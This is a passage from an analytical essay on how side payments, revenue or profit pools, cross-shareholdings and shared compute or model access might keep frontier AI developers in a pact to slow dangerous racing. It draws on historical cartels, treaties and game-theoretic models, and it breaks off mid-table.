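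Such a system depends on honest reports, and a company could hide some of its sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) works out conditions under which companies would report truthfully and pay what they owed, and argues that these fit the practices of the vitamin and citric acid cartels. The prospect that the cartel would break down helped keep members honest. Some members also made open threats. At a 1993 meeting of the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, the FBI recorded an ADM executive warning competitors that his company would flood the market unless it received a bigger share.

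The members also paid outsiders. When the American producer Coors threatened to disrupt the vitamin B2 market, Roche bought about half of Coors's capacity for 1993 and BASF paid part of the cost. But paying off every possible competitor would have been far too expensive. Chinese companies expanded production of citric acid and vitamin C, and the vitamin C cartel collapsed in 1995.

The authorities ended most of the other cartels. The FBI raided ADM in June 1995 over lysine, and the investigation spread to citric acid. In 1999 Rhône-Poulenc, a member of the vitamin cartel, cooperated with American prosecutors, who fined Roche $500 million and BASF $225 million. The European Commission added fines of €855 million in 2001. Payments between members did not stop them from reporting each other once a government rewarded the first to confess. Undetected cartels are missing from the record, so these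 cases cannot show how long such payments usually last.

A year-end settlement suits a market where overselling does no lasting harm. A developer that trained a model faster than the pact allowed could pay for the extra months, but it could not give the others back their lost time or undo the added danger. Payments would have to depend on what it did during the training run. Chinese competition is a closer parallel, because a pact of American developers would lose customers to any Chinese company that stayed outside, and the members could not afford to buy out every such company.

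### Payments that failed

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the ITT area of Yasuní National Park if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what the oil was expected to earn. A trust fund run by the United Nations Development Programme opened in 2010. By August 2013 donors had promised about $116 million and deposited about $13 million, less than half of one per cent of the target. Correa cancelled the plan, and oil production began in 2016.

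Anyone could have seen whether Ecuador was drilling, so monitoring was not the problem. Every country would benefit from the unburned oil and the protected forest whether or not it paid, so each could leave others to pay. Donors also had reason to doubt a promise that a later government could reverse. The fund offered certificates entitling donors to a refund if drilling began, but donors still had to trust Ecuador to honour them. In 2023 about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there, without any payment from abroad.

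Ecuador's plan depended on many donors acting separately, and those that gave nothing faced no penalty. Paying to prevent AI catastrophe has the same weakness if the money is meant to come from governments or foundations in general. The Montreal Protocol's fund instead assessed each rich country's share in advance.

North Korea's Agreed Framework with the United States failed in a different way. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two new reactors less suited to making weapons. International inspectors watched the frozen site, and the freeze held there for eight years. But the oil often arrived late, and construction of the new reactors fell years behind. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors,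 and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The payments probably delayed the plutonium programme, but each side could point to something the other had not delivered, and inspectors could see only the work named in the deal. AI developers also have more than one way to build better models. A pact that paid developers to shorten training runs could leave them free to improve their algorithms or secretly use their best models to design the next ones.

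Some payments increase the activity they are meant to reduce. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that some plants produced more HFC-23 when they could claim credits than when they could not. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. A pact that paid developers according to how much dangerous work they gave up could encourage them to plan more of it, and only a baseline set before anyone expected payment would prevent that.

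### Where AI developers stand

AI developers are better placed than governments were in one respect. The frontier companies are about as few in number as the members of a cartel, and they deal with one another constantly. They would not need to persuade nearly two hundred countries, and they could make small monthly payments instead of one large payment in advance.

AI developers have much less to threaten one another with. The treaties on seals and CFCs relied on governments that could close their markets to outsiders, and the developers' equivalent of the cartels' threat to flood the market would be a threat to race. Developers would need governments, or the suppliers of something every developer must have, to penalize those that stay out.

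Outsiders can only partly check whether an AI developer is keeping to a pact. Large training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but nobody outside a company can easily see what its researchers and models are doing inside them. Embedded evaluators could, if the companies gave them the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. Even then, a payer would want to release the money in frequent instalments, since a developer that cheated for a few months might no longer need the next payment.

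## Could sharing revenue, profit or ownership keep developers in?

A developer that thinks it may win the race will not stay in a pact for small monthly payments. Sharing the winnings addresses this more directly, because it makes winning worth less and losing worth more.

### What a pool does to the prize

Suppose that n developers compete for a prize W. They agree that the winner will put a fraction s of it into a pool, which all n of them, including the winner, will divide equally. The winner keeps (1 − s)W and takes back sW/n, so it ends up with

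W(1 − s + s/n).

Each loser gets sW/n, and the gap between winning and losing falls from W to (1 − s)W.

With four developers, a prize of 100 and s = 0.4, the winner pays in 40 and takes back 10. It ends up with 70 and each loser with 10, so the gap is 60 instead of 100.

A smaller gap makes dangerous shortcuts less attractive. Suppose each of the four has a 25 per cent chance of winning, and one finds a shortcut that would raise its chance to 30 per cent but might cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Without the pool, it gains by taking the shortcut whenever the chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. The pool lowers that limit to about 11 per cent. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the developer would still gain by running a one-in-ten risk of disaster.

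The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result. The pool lowers the enmity between teams from 1 to about 0.86 (60/70, the gap between what the winner and a loser get, divided by what the winner gets). With four teams and a capability ceiling of 1, this cuts the chance of disaster only from 75 to 71 per cent. For every team to take full precautions, two teams would have to pool two thirds of the prize, and four teams about 92 per cent. These figures are an inference from the model, which does not include a pool.

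Another limit is that only money can be pooled. If half of the prize of 100 is power or prestige, pooling 40 per cent of the money narrows the gap between winner and loser only from 100 to 80. Money also does little to reassure a developer that fears what a rival would do with a decisive lead.

### The firm that is about to win

When the four firms have equal chances of winning, each can expect 25 with or without the pool. In the pool, a firm has a one-in-four chance of keeping 70 and a three-in-four chance of receiving 10, which averages 25. But once the winner is known, that firm would gain 30 by leaving, the amount it owes the others.

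A firm may want to leave the pool well before anyone has won. If its probability of winning is p, it can expect 10 + 60p inside the pool and 100p outside it, if leaving changes nothing else. Leaving is therefore worth more once p exceeds one quarter. With n firms the threshold is 1/n, whatever fraction they pool. A firm whose chance has risen to one half expects 40 inside and 50 outside. It would still stay if it believed that leaving would add more than a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, but a confident front-runner may not believe that.

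The firms could divide the pool according to each firm's initial chance of winning instead of equally. This would stop the early favourite from refusing to join, but the chances will change, and whichever firm moves ahead will want to leave. So the firms have to pay early, or commit the money in a way the eventual winner cannot undo.

Developers could pay early by contributing part of each month's income while the race is still open. These payments are hard to evade, but current income may be tiny compared with the prize. If winning is worth a hundred times a year's revenue, pooling this year's revenue barely reduces the incentive to race.

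### Revenue or profit

A profit pool looks fairer, since nobody has to pay out of money it doesn't have, but a developer can wipe out its profit by spending more, most obviously on computing power. In the pool of four, each extra dollar a developer spends on compute cuts its contribution by 40 cents and its own share of the pool by 10 cents. The developer bears 70 cents of the cost and its rivals bear the other 30, so a pact meant to slow developers down would subsidise their chips.

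Unlike profit sharing, revenue sharing discourages expansion, because the developer pays the whole cost of its compute and keeps only 70 cents of each dollar it brings in. On a project that costs 100 and brings in 120, the developer gains 14 under a profit pool but loses 16 under a revenue pool, so it goes ahead only under the profit pool. This slows the expansion of safe products too. It does nothing to slow a developer that keeps its best model in-house and uses it for research, because such a model earns no revenue to share.

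Anthropic's accounts show how much a payment based on revenue can differ from one based on profit. Rai reports in *Anthropic IPO* that revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 per cent from the second, which puts the second at about $11.5 billion. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Ten per cent of its profit would have been $97 million in the second quarter and nothing in the third. Ten per cent of its revenue would have been about $1.2 billion in the second quarter, more than the whole operating profit, and $1.7 billion in the third, which would have quadrupled the loss.

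The partners would also have to agree on what counts as profit. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the same period, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Most of the difference between the loss and the other two figures comes from $72 billion of accounting charges for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

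Auditors can check revenue more easily, though companies can also count it in different ways. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that Anthropic made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Anthropic books the platforms' fees as an expense, but a developer that subtracted them first would report less revenue for the same business. Google's AI revenue is harder to separate, because Google sells AI inside other products. Its cloud division's revenue of $30.7 billion for the third quarter includes subscriptions to its office software. A revenue pool would therefore suit Anthropic and OpenAI much better than Google or Meta.

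### Shares in one another

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by exchanging shares. A share gives its holder a claim on the future prize as well as this year's income, and the issuer hands it over before anyone knows who will win. If the issuer then pulls ahead, it cannot simply decline to pay, because the others already own part of it.

Four firms that each held 10 per cent of each of the other three would come close to the pool with s = 0.4. If one of them won the prize of 100, its outside shareholders would get about 73 and those of each losing firm about 9, compared with 70 and 10 under the pool. The figures differ slightly because the winner owns part of the losers, so some of what they receive comes back to it.

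Shares also have weaknesses. The issuer can't take them back, but the recipient can sell them, keeping the payment while losing its interest in the rival's success. The issuer can also shrink the stake by selling new shares to others. And ordinary shares don't depend on restraint, so a developer that received 10 per cent of a rival could keep racing and still benefit from the stake. A pact could make the shares conditional on restraint by placing them in a trust, which would release a few each quarter after evaluators had confirmed that the recipient was keeping to the terms. The trust would also bar their sale until the pact ended.

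Firms that differ in size and business would also struggle to agree on the terms of a share swap. Ten per cent of Anthropic, at its November valuation of about $1.5 trillion, is worth $150 billion. The same money would buy only about 4 per cent of Alphabet, Google's parent, and most of that stake would be a claim on advertising and search. Alphabet might have to create a separate class of shares linked to its AI business.

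### The stakes that already exist

Large companies already own parts of the two most prominent independent developers. The table gives the position in the autumn of 2026.

| Holder and developer | Stake | Revenue the developer shares | Compute it has promised to buy from the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% | Reportedly 20%, until 2030, up to a cap | $250 billion, on top of earlier orders |
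| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, without votes | Fees on sales through Amazon's cloud | At least $110 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7%, without votes | Fees on sales through Google's cloud | $111 billion |

The figure for Microsoft's stake comes from its filing of 28 October, as described in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Neither company has confirmed the 20 per cent. The figures for the Anthropic stakes come from Anthropic's amended prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which adds that Amazon would own 23.8 per cent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes. Reuters estimates that the cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales made through them in 2025.

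Microsoft and OpenAI come closest to a pool, because each paid the other a share of its AI revenue until they rewrote their deal in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Microsoft (2026) announced that its payments would end and that OpenAI's would continue at the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion and OpenAI's saving at $97 billion. OpenAI would therefore have owed about $135 billion under the old terms.

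This is roughly what the pool example predicts. As OpenAI grew, its payments grew too, and it found a way to pay less. But it had to negotiate, and Microsoft got something in return. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's payments would have ended once an expert panel verified that it had built AGI, which is when they would have mattered most. They now continue whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. A safety pact would also need to ensure that the winner keeps paying.

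None of these payments comes with a promise of restraint, though Microsoft's deal with OpenAI once did. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that the October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier contract had restricted. Microsoft kept its stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI. By its earnings call of April 2026, it was selling its own MAI models to business customers while still using OpenAI's intellectual property to cut its costs. The stake did not keep Microsoft from competing once the contract no longer did.

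Google and Anthropic are a better test of cross-ownership, since both build frontier models. If Google takes $100 of profit from Anthropic, it loses $13.70 through its stake in Anthropic, for a net gain of $86.30. The stake therefore gives Google a modest reason to compete less hard with Anthropic. Anthropic owns no corresponding part of Google, so it has as much reason to compete as before.

Even Google's stake in Anthropic may be too small to affect Google's decisions. It was worth $125 billion to $140 billion at Anthropic's asking prices, about 4 per cent of Alphabet's market value. Nobody can say whether Google would have released its Gemini 4 models faster without the stake.

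As a supplier, Google earns more when Anthropic trains more. Anthropic must pay for most of its cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage", so a pause would not cut Google's income at once, but it would make a larger contract next time less likely. The same contracts make restraint more expensive for Anthropic, which pays for the chips whether or not it uses them. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in aicentral, argues that such stakes align the companies' incentives without any agreement between them. They do, but towards the growth of the whole AI business, because a company whose stake gains value with each advance in capability has no particular reason to want those advances delayed.

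Reuters notes that these arrangements also let cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate compute. A pact might use this information for monitoring, but a rival could just as easily use it to compete.

Existing stakes mostly link a developer to its supplier. To soften a race, developers would have to hold stakes in each other that are large enough to matter to the bigger company. Antitrust authorities would look closely at any such exchange of stakes, or at a revenue pool.

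### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise did not depend on being paid. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the clause as part of the Charter on OpenAI's website, so the promise was still published after seven years. It is doubtful that OpenAI would still act on it. In November 2026, according to UA.News, the company said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control of it, but it did not offer to stand aside for a rival.

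The wording lets OpenAI decide for itself which projects share its values and which are close to success, and if it believes it is in the lead, it never has to consider other projects at all. When the leading developers are only weeks or months apart, it may never be clear that one project is about to finish first. No outsider can enforce the promise, since OpenAI made it to the public and not to any particular developer.

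A pool would make such a promise easier to keep. Suppose that staying in the race costs a developer another 12. Without a pool, it does better to drop out once its chance of winning falls below 12 per cent. With the pool of four, it keeps its share of 10 after dropping out, so staying in adds only 60 times its chance of winning to its expected payoff, and it does better to drop out once that chance falls below 20 per cent. The developer therefore gives up less by keeping its promise, and gives up least when its chances are poor, which is when it is meant to stop under the Charter.

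However, stopping to help a leading rival might not make anyone safer, because the rival could use the extra researchers and computing power to go faster. The help would have to go into safety work, or the rival would have to slow down in return.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The share sale and a private placement raised about $107 billion, on top of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. Few companies could more easily afford to pay a rival. But by Rai's count, Anthropic has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion on compute, so it will have to keep investors willing to supply more money.

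Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its managers. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry votes, but the founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. If the founders wanted to pay a rival for restraint, these shareholders could not vote down the payment.

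The law also doesn't require Anthropic to earn as much as it can. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated purpose. In Anthropic's case, that purpose is the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to mark down the stock. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors of an ordinary company had to accept, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

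Those directors still have to defend their choice. Under Delaware law, where Anthropic is incorporated, a court will normally accept a decision that was informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic is worth more than $20 billion. The listing has left the directors with the same freedom, but a small fund can now bring a case that only a few very large investors could have brought before.

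There is little precedent, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic has faced a mild version of that test. thezvi concluded from its prospectus that the company would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Yet eleven days after listing, it announced the delay to its next model. So a listed developer can hold back alone, at least for a while. Paying a rival to hold back is different, because the money leaves the company and investors can see exactly how much it paid.

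The strongest defence of such a payment would be that Anthropic makes more profit inside the pact than outside it, even after paying. Its directors would then be serving shareholders in the ordinary way, and the directors of Alphabet or Microsoft could make the same case. The payment is harder to defend if the pact is worthwhile only because the directors put a high value on avoiding a catastrophe. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can count that value openly. An ordinary company would have to argue that a catastrophe would also ruin its shareholders. That is true, but the strength of the argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can establish.

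Investors do not object to a company paying its rivals in itself. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's company, up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029. At full capacity, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, nearly half of what it was earning a month in October. That money buys computing power, whereas a payment for restraint would buy a slower competitor and a somewhat lower chance of disaster, neither of which Anthropic could record on its balance sheet.

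Many of the new shareholders might not mind such payments. A fund that invests in the whole market owns shares in Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, so a payment from one to another moves money between companies it already owns, while the lower risk protects all its holdings. Its interests are closer to those of the pact as a whole than to those of any one member. But Anthropic's founders, not these funds, control the company, and most of what the founders own is Anthropic stock.

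## Can compute or model access be traded for restraint?

Anthropic pays SpaceXAI billions of dollars to use its chips. In a safety pact, a developer could instead receive compute, or access to a rival's best model, in return for holding back.

### Why pay in kind?

A single cash payment requires one side to trust the other, whether it comes before or after the restraint. Compute and model access can be supplied gradually. A company that rents chips to a rival, or runs its model for the rival on its own servers, can stop if the rival breaks the terms, so neither side risks much on any one day. Small monthly payments would limit the risk nearly as well, so this alone is a weak reason to avoid cash.

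A stronger reason is that compute or access may be worth more to the receiver than the giver loses by sharing it. In the earlier example, the fast follower C would stay in the pact for an extra 4. If a rival's unreleased model is worth 5 to C, and the rival loses only 2 by sharing it, the rival can keep C in the pact and lose half as much as it would by paying C 4.

The lease that Anthropic signed in May 2026 suggests how wide this difference can be. It covered Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company had built to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Anthropic wanted the site for inference (running a finished model for customers), where the mixture of chips mattered less,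 according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic badly needed capacity. It had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying that revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold rate. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an analyst who expected the lease to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, more than $2.5 billion of it cash profit, because Musk's company had already paid for the building and the chips.

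Even so, giving the compute away might not have been cheap for the company. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX, the parent company, told regulators that other customers would easily take up the capacity if Anthropic left, because frontier compute was scarce. A developer that gives away chips it could have rented out loses the whole rent, so the gift costs it as much as cash would. A saving is more likely when the gift is access to a model that its owner does not sell. The receiver can't buy that model at any price, and the owner gives up only whatever advantage it had from keeping the model to itself.

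Weaker developers can also offer compute as a side payment. In the three-firm example, the middle firm and the laggard had to pay the leader. A leader has little use for their models, but it may be short of chips.

Payment in compute or model access risks making the receiver better at racing. Suppose a year's use of the rival's model keeps C in the pact. If C uses that model to build a better one of its own, it might need a payment worth 7 instead of 4 to stay the following year. The rival would be paying more each year to keep a competitor that its own payments had strengthened. Cash has this problem too, but compute and strong models can be used directly for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day rule for its own new models is based on the same worry.

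### A leader that shares its discoveries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, asked whether a similar trade could prevent a race in AI. Their players are two states, each with a stock of AI discoveries, and one starts ahead. In each period:

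1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident costs both states λ.
3. Each discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ of bringing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on the winner earns τ in every period and the loser pays κ.
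4. If there is no breakthrough, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

The leader earns α per period from a discovery that it alone has, and each developer earns α/2 if both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore moves α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard and adds nothing to their total. The gain from a deal comes from the research that the laggard no longer does, which would have cost money and caused accidents.

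In the deal Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts research, both return to racing permanently. The laggard's knowledge grows about as fast as it would have through its own research, without the expense, and the leader knows it will reach the breakthrough first.

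Whether both states accept depends on how far apart they are. The second column below comes from one of the draft's illustrations, in which ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, and each state's research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 a period for both of them.

| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard accepts the deal | Leader shares |
|---|---|---|---|
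| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard one step behind would rather try to win than accept the deal. A leader three steps ahead would rather keep its next discovery, which earns it an extra 0.45 in every period, and take a small risk of losing. Both prefer the deal only at a gap of two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires high stakes. When they cut the penalty for losing, κ, from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

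The gap between the leader and the laggard matters less when ordinary discoveries are worth little. A laggard far enough behind then gives up on its own, or the leader shares to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. When ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, both states race whatever the gap.

They also compared sharing with cash. If the leader pays cash, the laggard learns nothing, and the gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would not bother to race. The leader could stop paying at that point, so the laggard would go back to racing when it was nine behind, while it still had some chance. Knowing this, the leader would not pay when the gap was eight. The same reasoning rules out every earlier payment, so the two never make a deal. Sharing avoids this because the laggard always stays close enough to threaten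 to race again.

Sharing discoveries works where cash fails if discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away. In other cases both work, and in some only cash does. If discoveries are rare, for instance, the laggard can expect to collect money for so long that it doesn't mind that the payments will end. AI developers today make discoveries quickly, but several think a decisive breakthrough is close, and a laggard that agrees would rather try for it than accept old discoveries.

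Perfect monitoring is not essential in this model. Stafford and Trager found that a laggard able to do secret research while still receiving discoveries would cheat in some cases, but not in others, where the breakthrough was too distant or accidents too harmful. If the laggard could not see what the leader had discovered, the deal could still hold if the leader shared one discovery every few periods on a fixed schedule. Bad luck could also end the deal, because the laggard could not tell a leader with nothing left to share from one withholding discoveries.

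The nuclear bargain has a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only stopped weapons from spreading. Other countries refused to give up weapons without something in return, so the final 1968 version guaranteed them access to civilian technology. About 40 countries could now build a weapon, and nine have. But Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow in which countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. Fuhrmann also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most of the big suppliers began to require countries to join a non-proliferation agreement before helping them. Civilian help seems to have been safer with conditions, although countries that meant to build weapons may also have sought help most eagerly.

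### When the players are firms

The sharing deal depends on the laggard being able to start racing again, and a state can restart a research programme more easily than a company can. A company that stopped frontier research would lose its best researchers, and probably its investors soon after. It might have every discovery up to last year but nobody left who could use them. Once the leader noticed, it could stop sharing. Stafford and Trager suggest that a laggard could keep working in related areas that don't bring it too close to the breakthrough, which would help a company keep its staff.

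Stafford and Trager reject a single large payment partly because no authority could make a state honour the deal afterwards. Courts can enforce contracts between firms, provided the contracts are legal, so cash could work better between firms than in their model.

Sharing would also cost firms more than it would cost states. Two states that both have a discovery split its value, but two firms that both sell it lose part of that value to customers because they cut prices to compete. There are also more than two frontier developers, so a leader that supplied one laggard would still have to worry about the others, which would ask for the same terms.

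The deal also does nothing to slow the leader. It reduces accidents because one state does research instead of two. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where all the risk comes from the most advanced firm, the same deal would leave the risk unchanged. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a close competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. This is plausible, but their model doesn't include safety spending. In a safety pact, the leader would have to promise to slow down as well as to share.

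### Cheaper compute can raise the risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at the other kind of payment. In their model, developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. With X_p units for performance and X_s for safety, a developer gets

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive a developer's work is, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The odds that it causes no disaster are s to 1, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. If any developer causes a disaster, they all lose the prize and suffer a further loss d.

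If cheaper compute leads a developer to buy c times as much for both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Safety improves if θ is less than α/β. If θ is greater, safety falls because the added performance creates more risk than the extra safety work removes. For example, two identical developers with α = β = 0.5 and s = 9 together face a 19 per cent chance of disaster. If each uses four times as much compute for both purposes, the chance falls to 14 per cent when θ = 0.5 and rises to 25 per cent when θ = 1.5.

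This arithmetic is only a guide, because developers can change the split as well as the total. But when Jensen and colleagues computed what identical developers would choose, they found the same dividing line, with cheaper compute raising the risk exactly when θ was greater than α/β. They tested many combinations of values but did not prove the result. Nobody knows whether θ is greater than α/β for real developers. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how safety scales with compute far less than how performance does.

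A pact would more likely give compute to one developer than to all of them. A modest discount on compute for one developer can raise the risk. A huge discount brings the risk close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, and it fails if a developer gains from better performance even without rivals. Rivals would not knowingly pay for their own defeat, but a government might fund the discount.

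Their results on whom to help are awkward for a pact:

- If safety gets much harder with performance, it is better to help the more productive developer than the weaker one. If it gets harder still, it is best to help neither.
- If safety gets only a little harder and every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because a larger gap would push it to cut corners.
- If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping a careful developer is safer when its rival wrongly thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two differ only a little, it can be better to help the less careful one.
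- If being careful means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to help the less careful one, since the careful one will not cut as many corners when it falls behind.

Under the sharing scheme, payments tend to go to the less careful developer, which has more to gain by leaving the pact. These payments lower the risk in some cases and raise it in others.

Jensen and colleagues studied unconditional discounts. They leave to future work the case that matters most here, in which a developer gets cheaper compute for promising a certain level of safety. A promise that covers only the donated compute is easy to get around. Suppose a developer uses 80 units of compute for capability and 20 for safety, and a rival gives it 20 more units for safety work only. The developer can do its safety work on the donated units and move its own 20 to capability, which then gets 100, without breaking the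 deal. A pact would have to limit all the compute that a member uses for capability, which is possible only if auditors can see how the member uses its compute.

### What developers already exchange

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too risky to release. The first partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop AI models themselves, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners use the model for defensive security work and share what they learn (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations, each of which must meet its security requirements (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*).

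Access to Anthropic's Mythos model is close to the kind of payment a pact could use. The model is valuable, few others have it, and Anthropic can set conditions that large companies accept. But the published conditions cover who may use Mythos, how securely, and for what purposes. None requires Google or Microsoft to slow its own AI development.

Anthropic could try to make its partners' access to Mythos conditional on restraint in training, but that would be hard to enforce. The partners use Mythos to find weaknesses in software that billions of people depend on, so cutting off a partner for training too fast would leave those people less safe. Access is also worth less to a developer whose own models are nearly as capable. If Google is only a few months behind, access to Mythos saves it a few months at most.

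Compute deals between rivals are much larger. Under the first version of the SpaceX lease, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The current agreements are larger. Neither side can cancel until January 2027 under one and March 2027 under the other, and after that each must give 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, according to a SpaceX filing cited in Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

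Musk has come closest to attaching a condition. He wrote that SpaceX would rent chips to developers that did enough to make AI benefit humanity, and that it could take the compute back from any whose AI harmed people. Willison (2026) quotes both posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Roytburg found no such clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract contains one. Even if it does, the condition concerns harm, not the speed of AI development. Musk has also given a purely commercial reason for wanting the compute back. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips itself if compute became scarce.

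None of the published terms makes compute or access conditional on restraint. SpaceX did not hold back either, since it was training Grok 5 at its newer data centre, Colossus 2, while leasing the older one to Anthropic.

The lease is still useful evidence about threats to cut off supply. SpaceX cannot end it quickly. Even if it gave notice on the first day allowed, Anthropic would keep the compute at least until April 2027, and the 90-day notice period is about twice the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial. Ending the lease would also hurt SpaceX. One customer provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, and IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Musk says he would be happy to have the compute back, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), and he may be sincere if another customer would take it at once.

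A company that depends on a rival's chips will prepare to lose them. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Each plan would weaken the threat of a cut-off.

### What the payer can take back

Developers could share the same technology in several forms, and these differ mainly in what is left with the receiver when the payments stop.

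| Payment | How the giver can stop it | What the receiver keeps |
|---|---|---|
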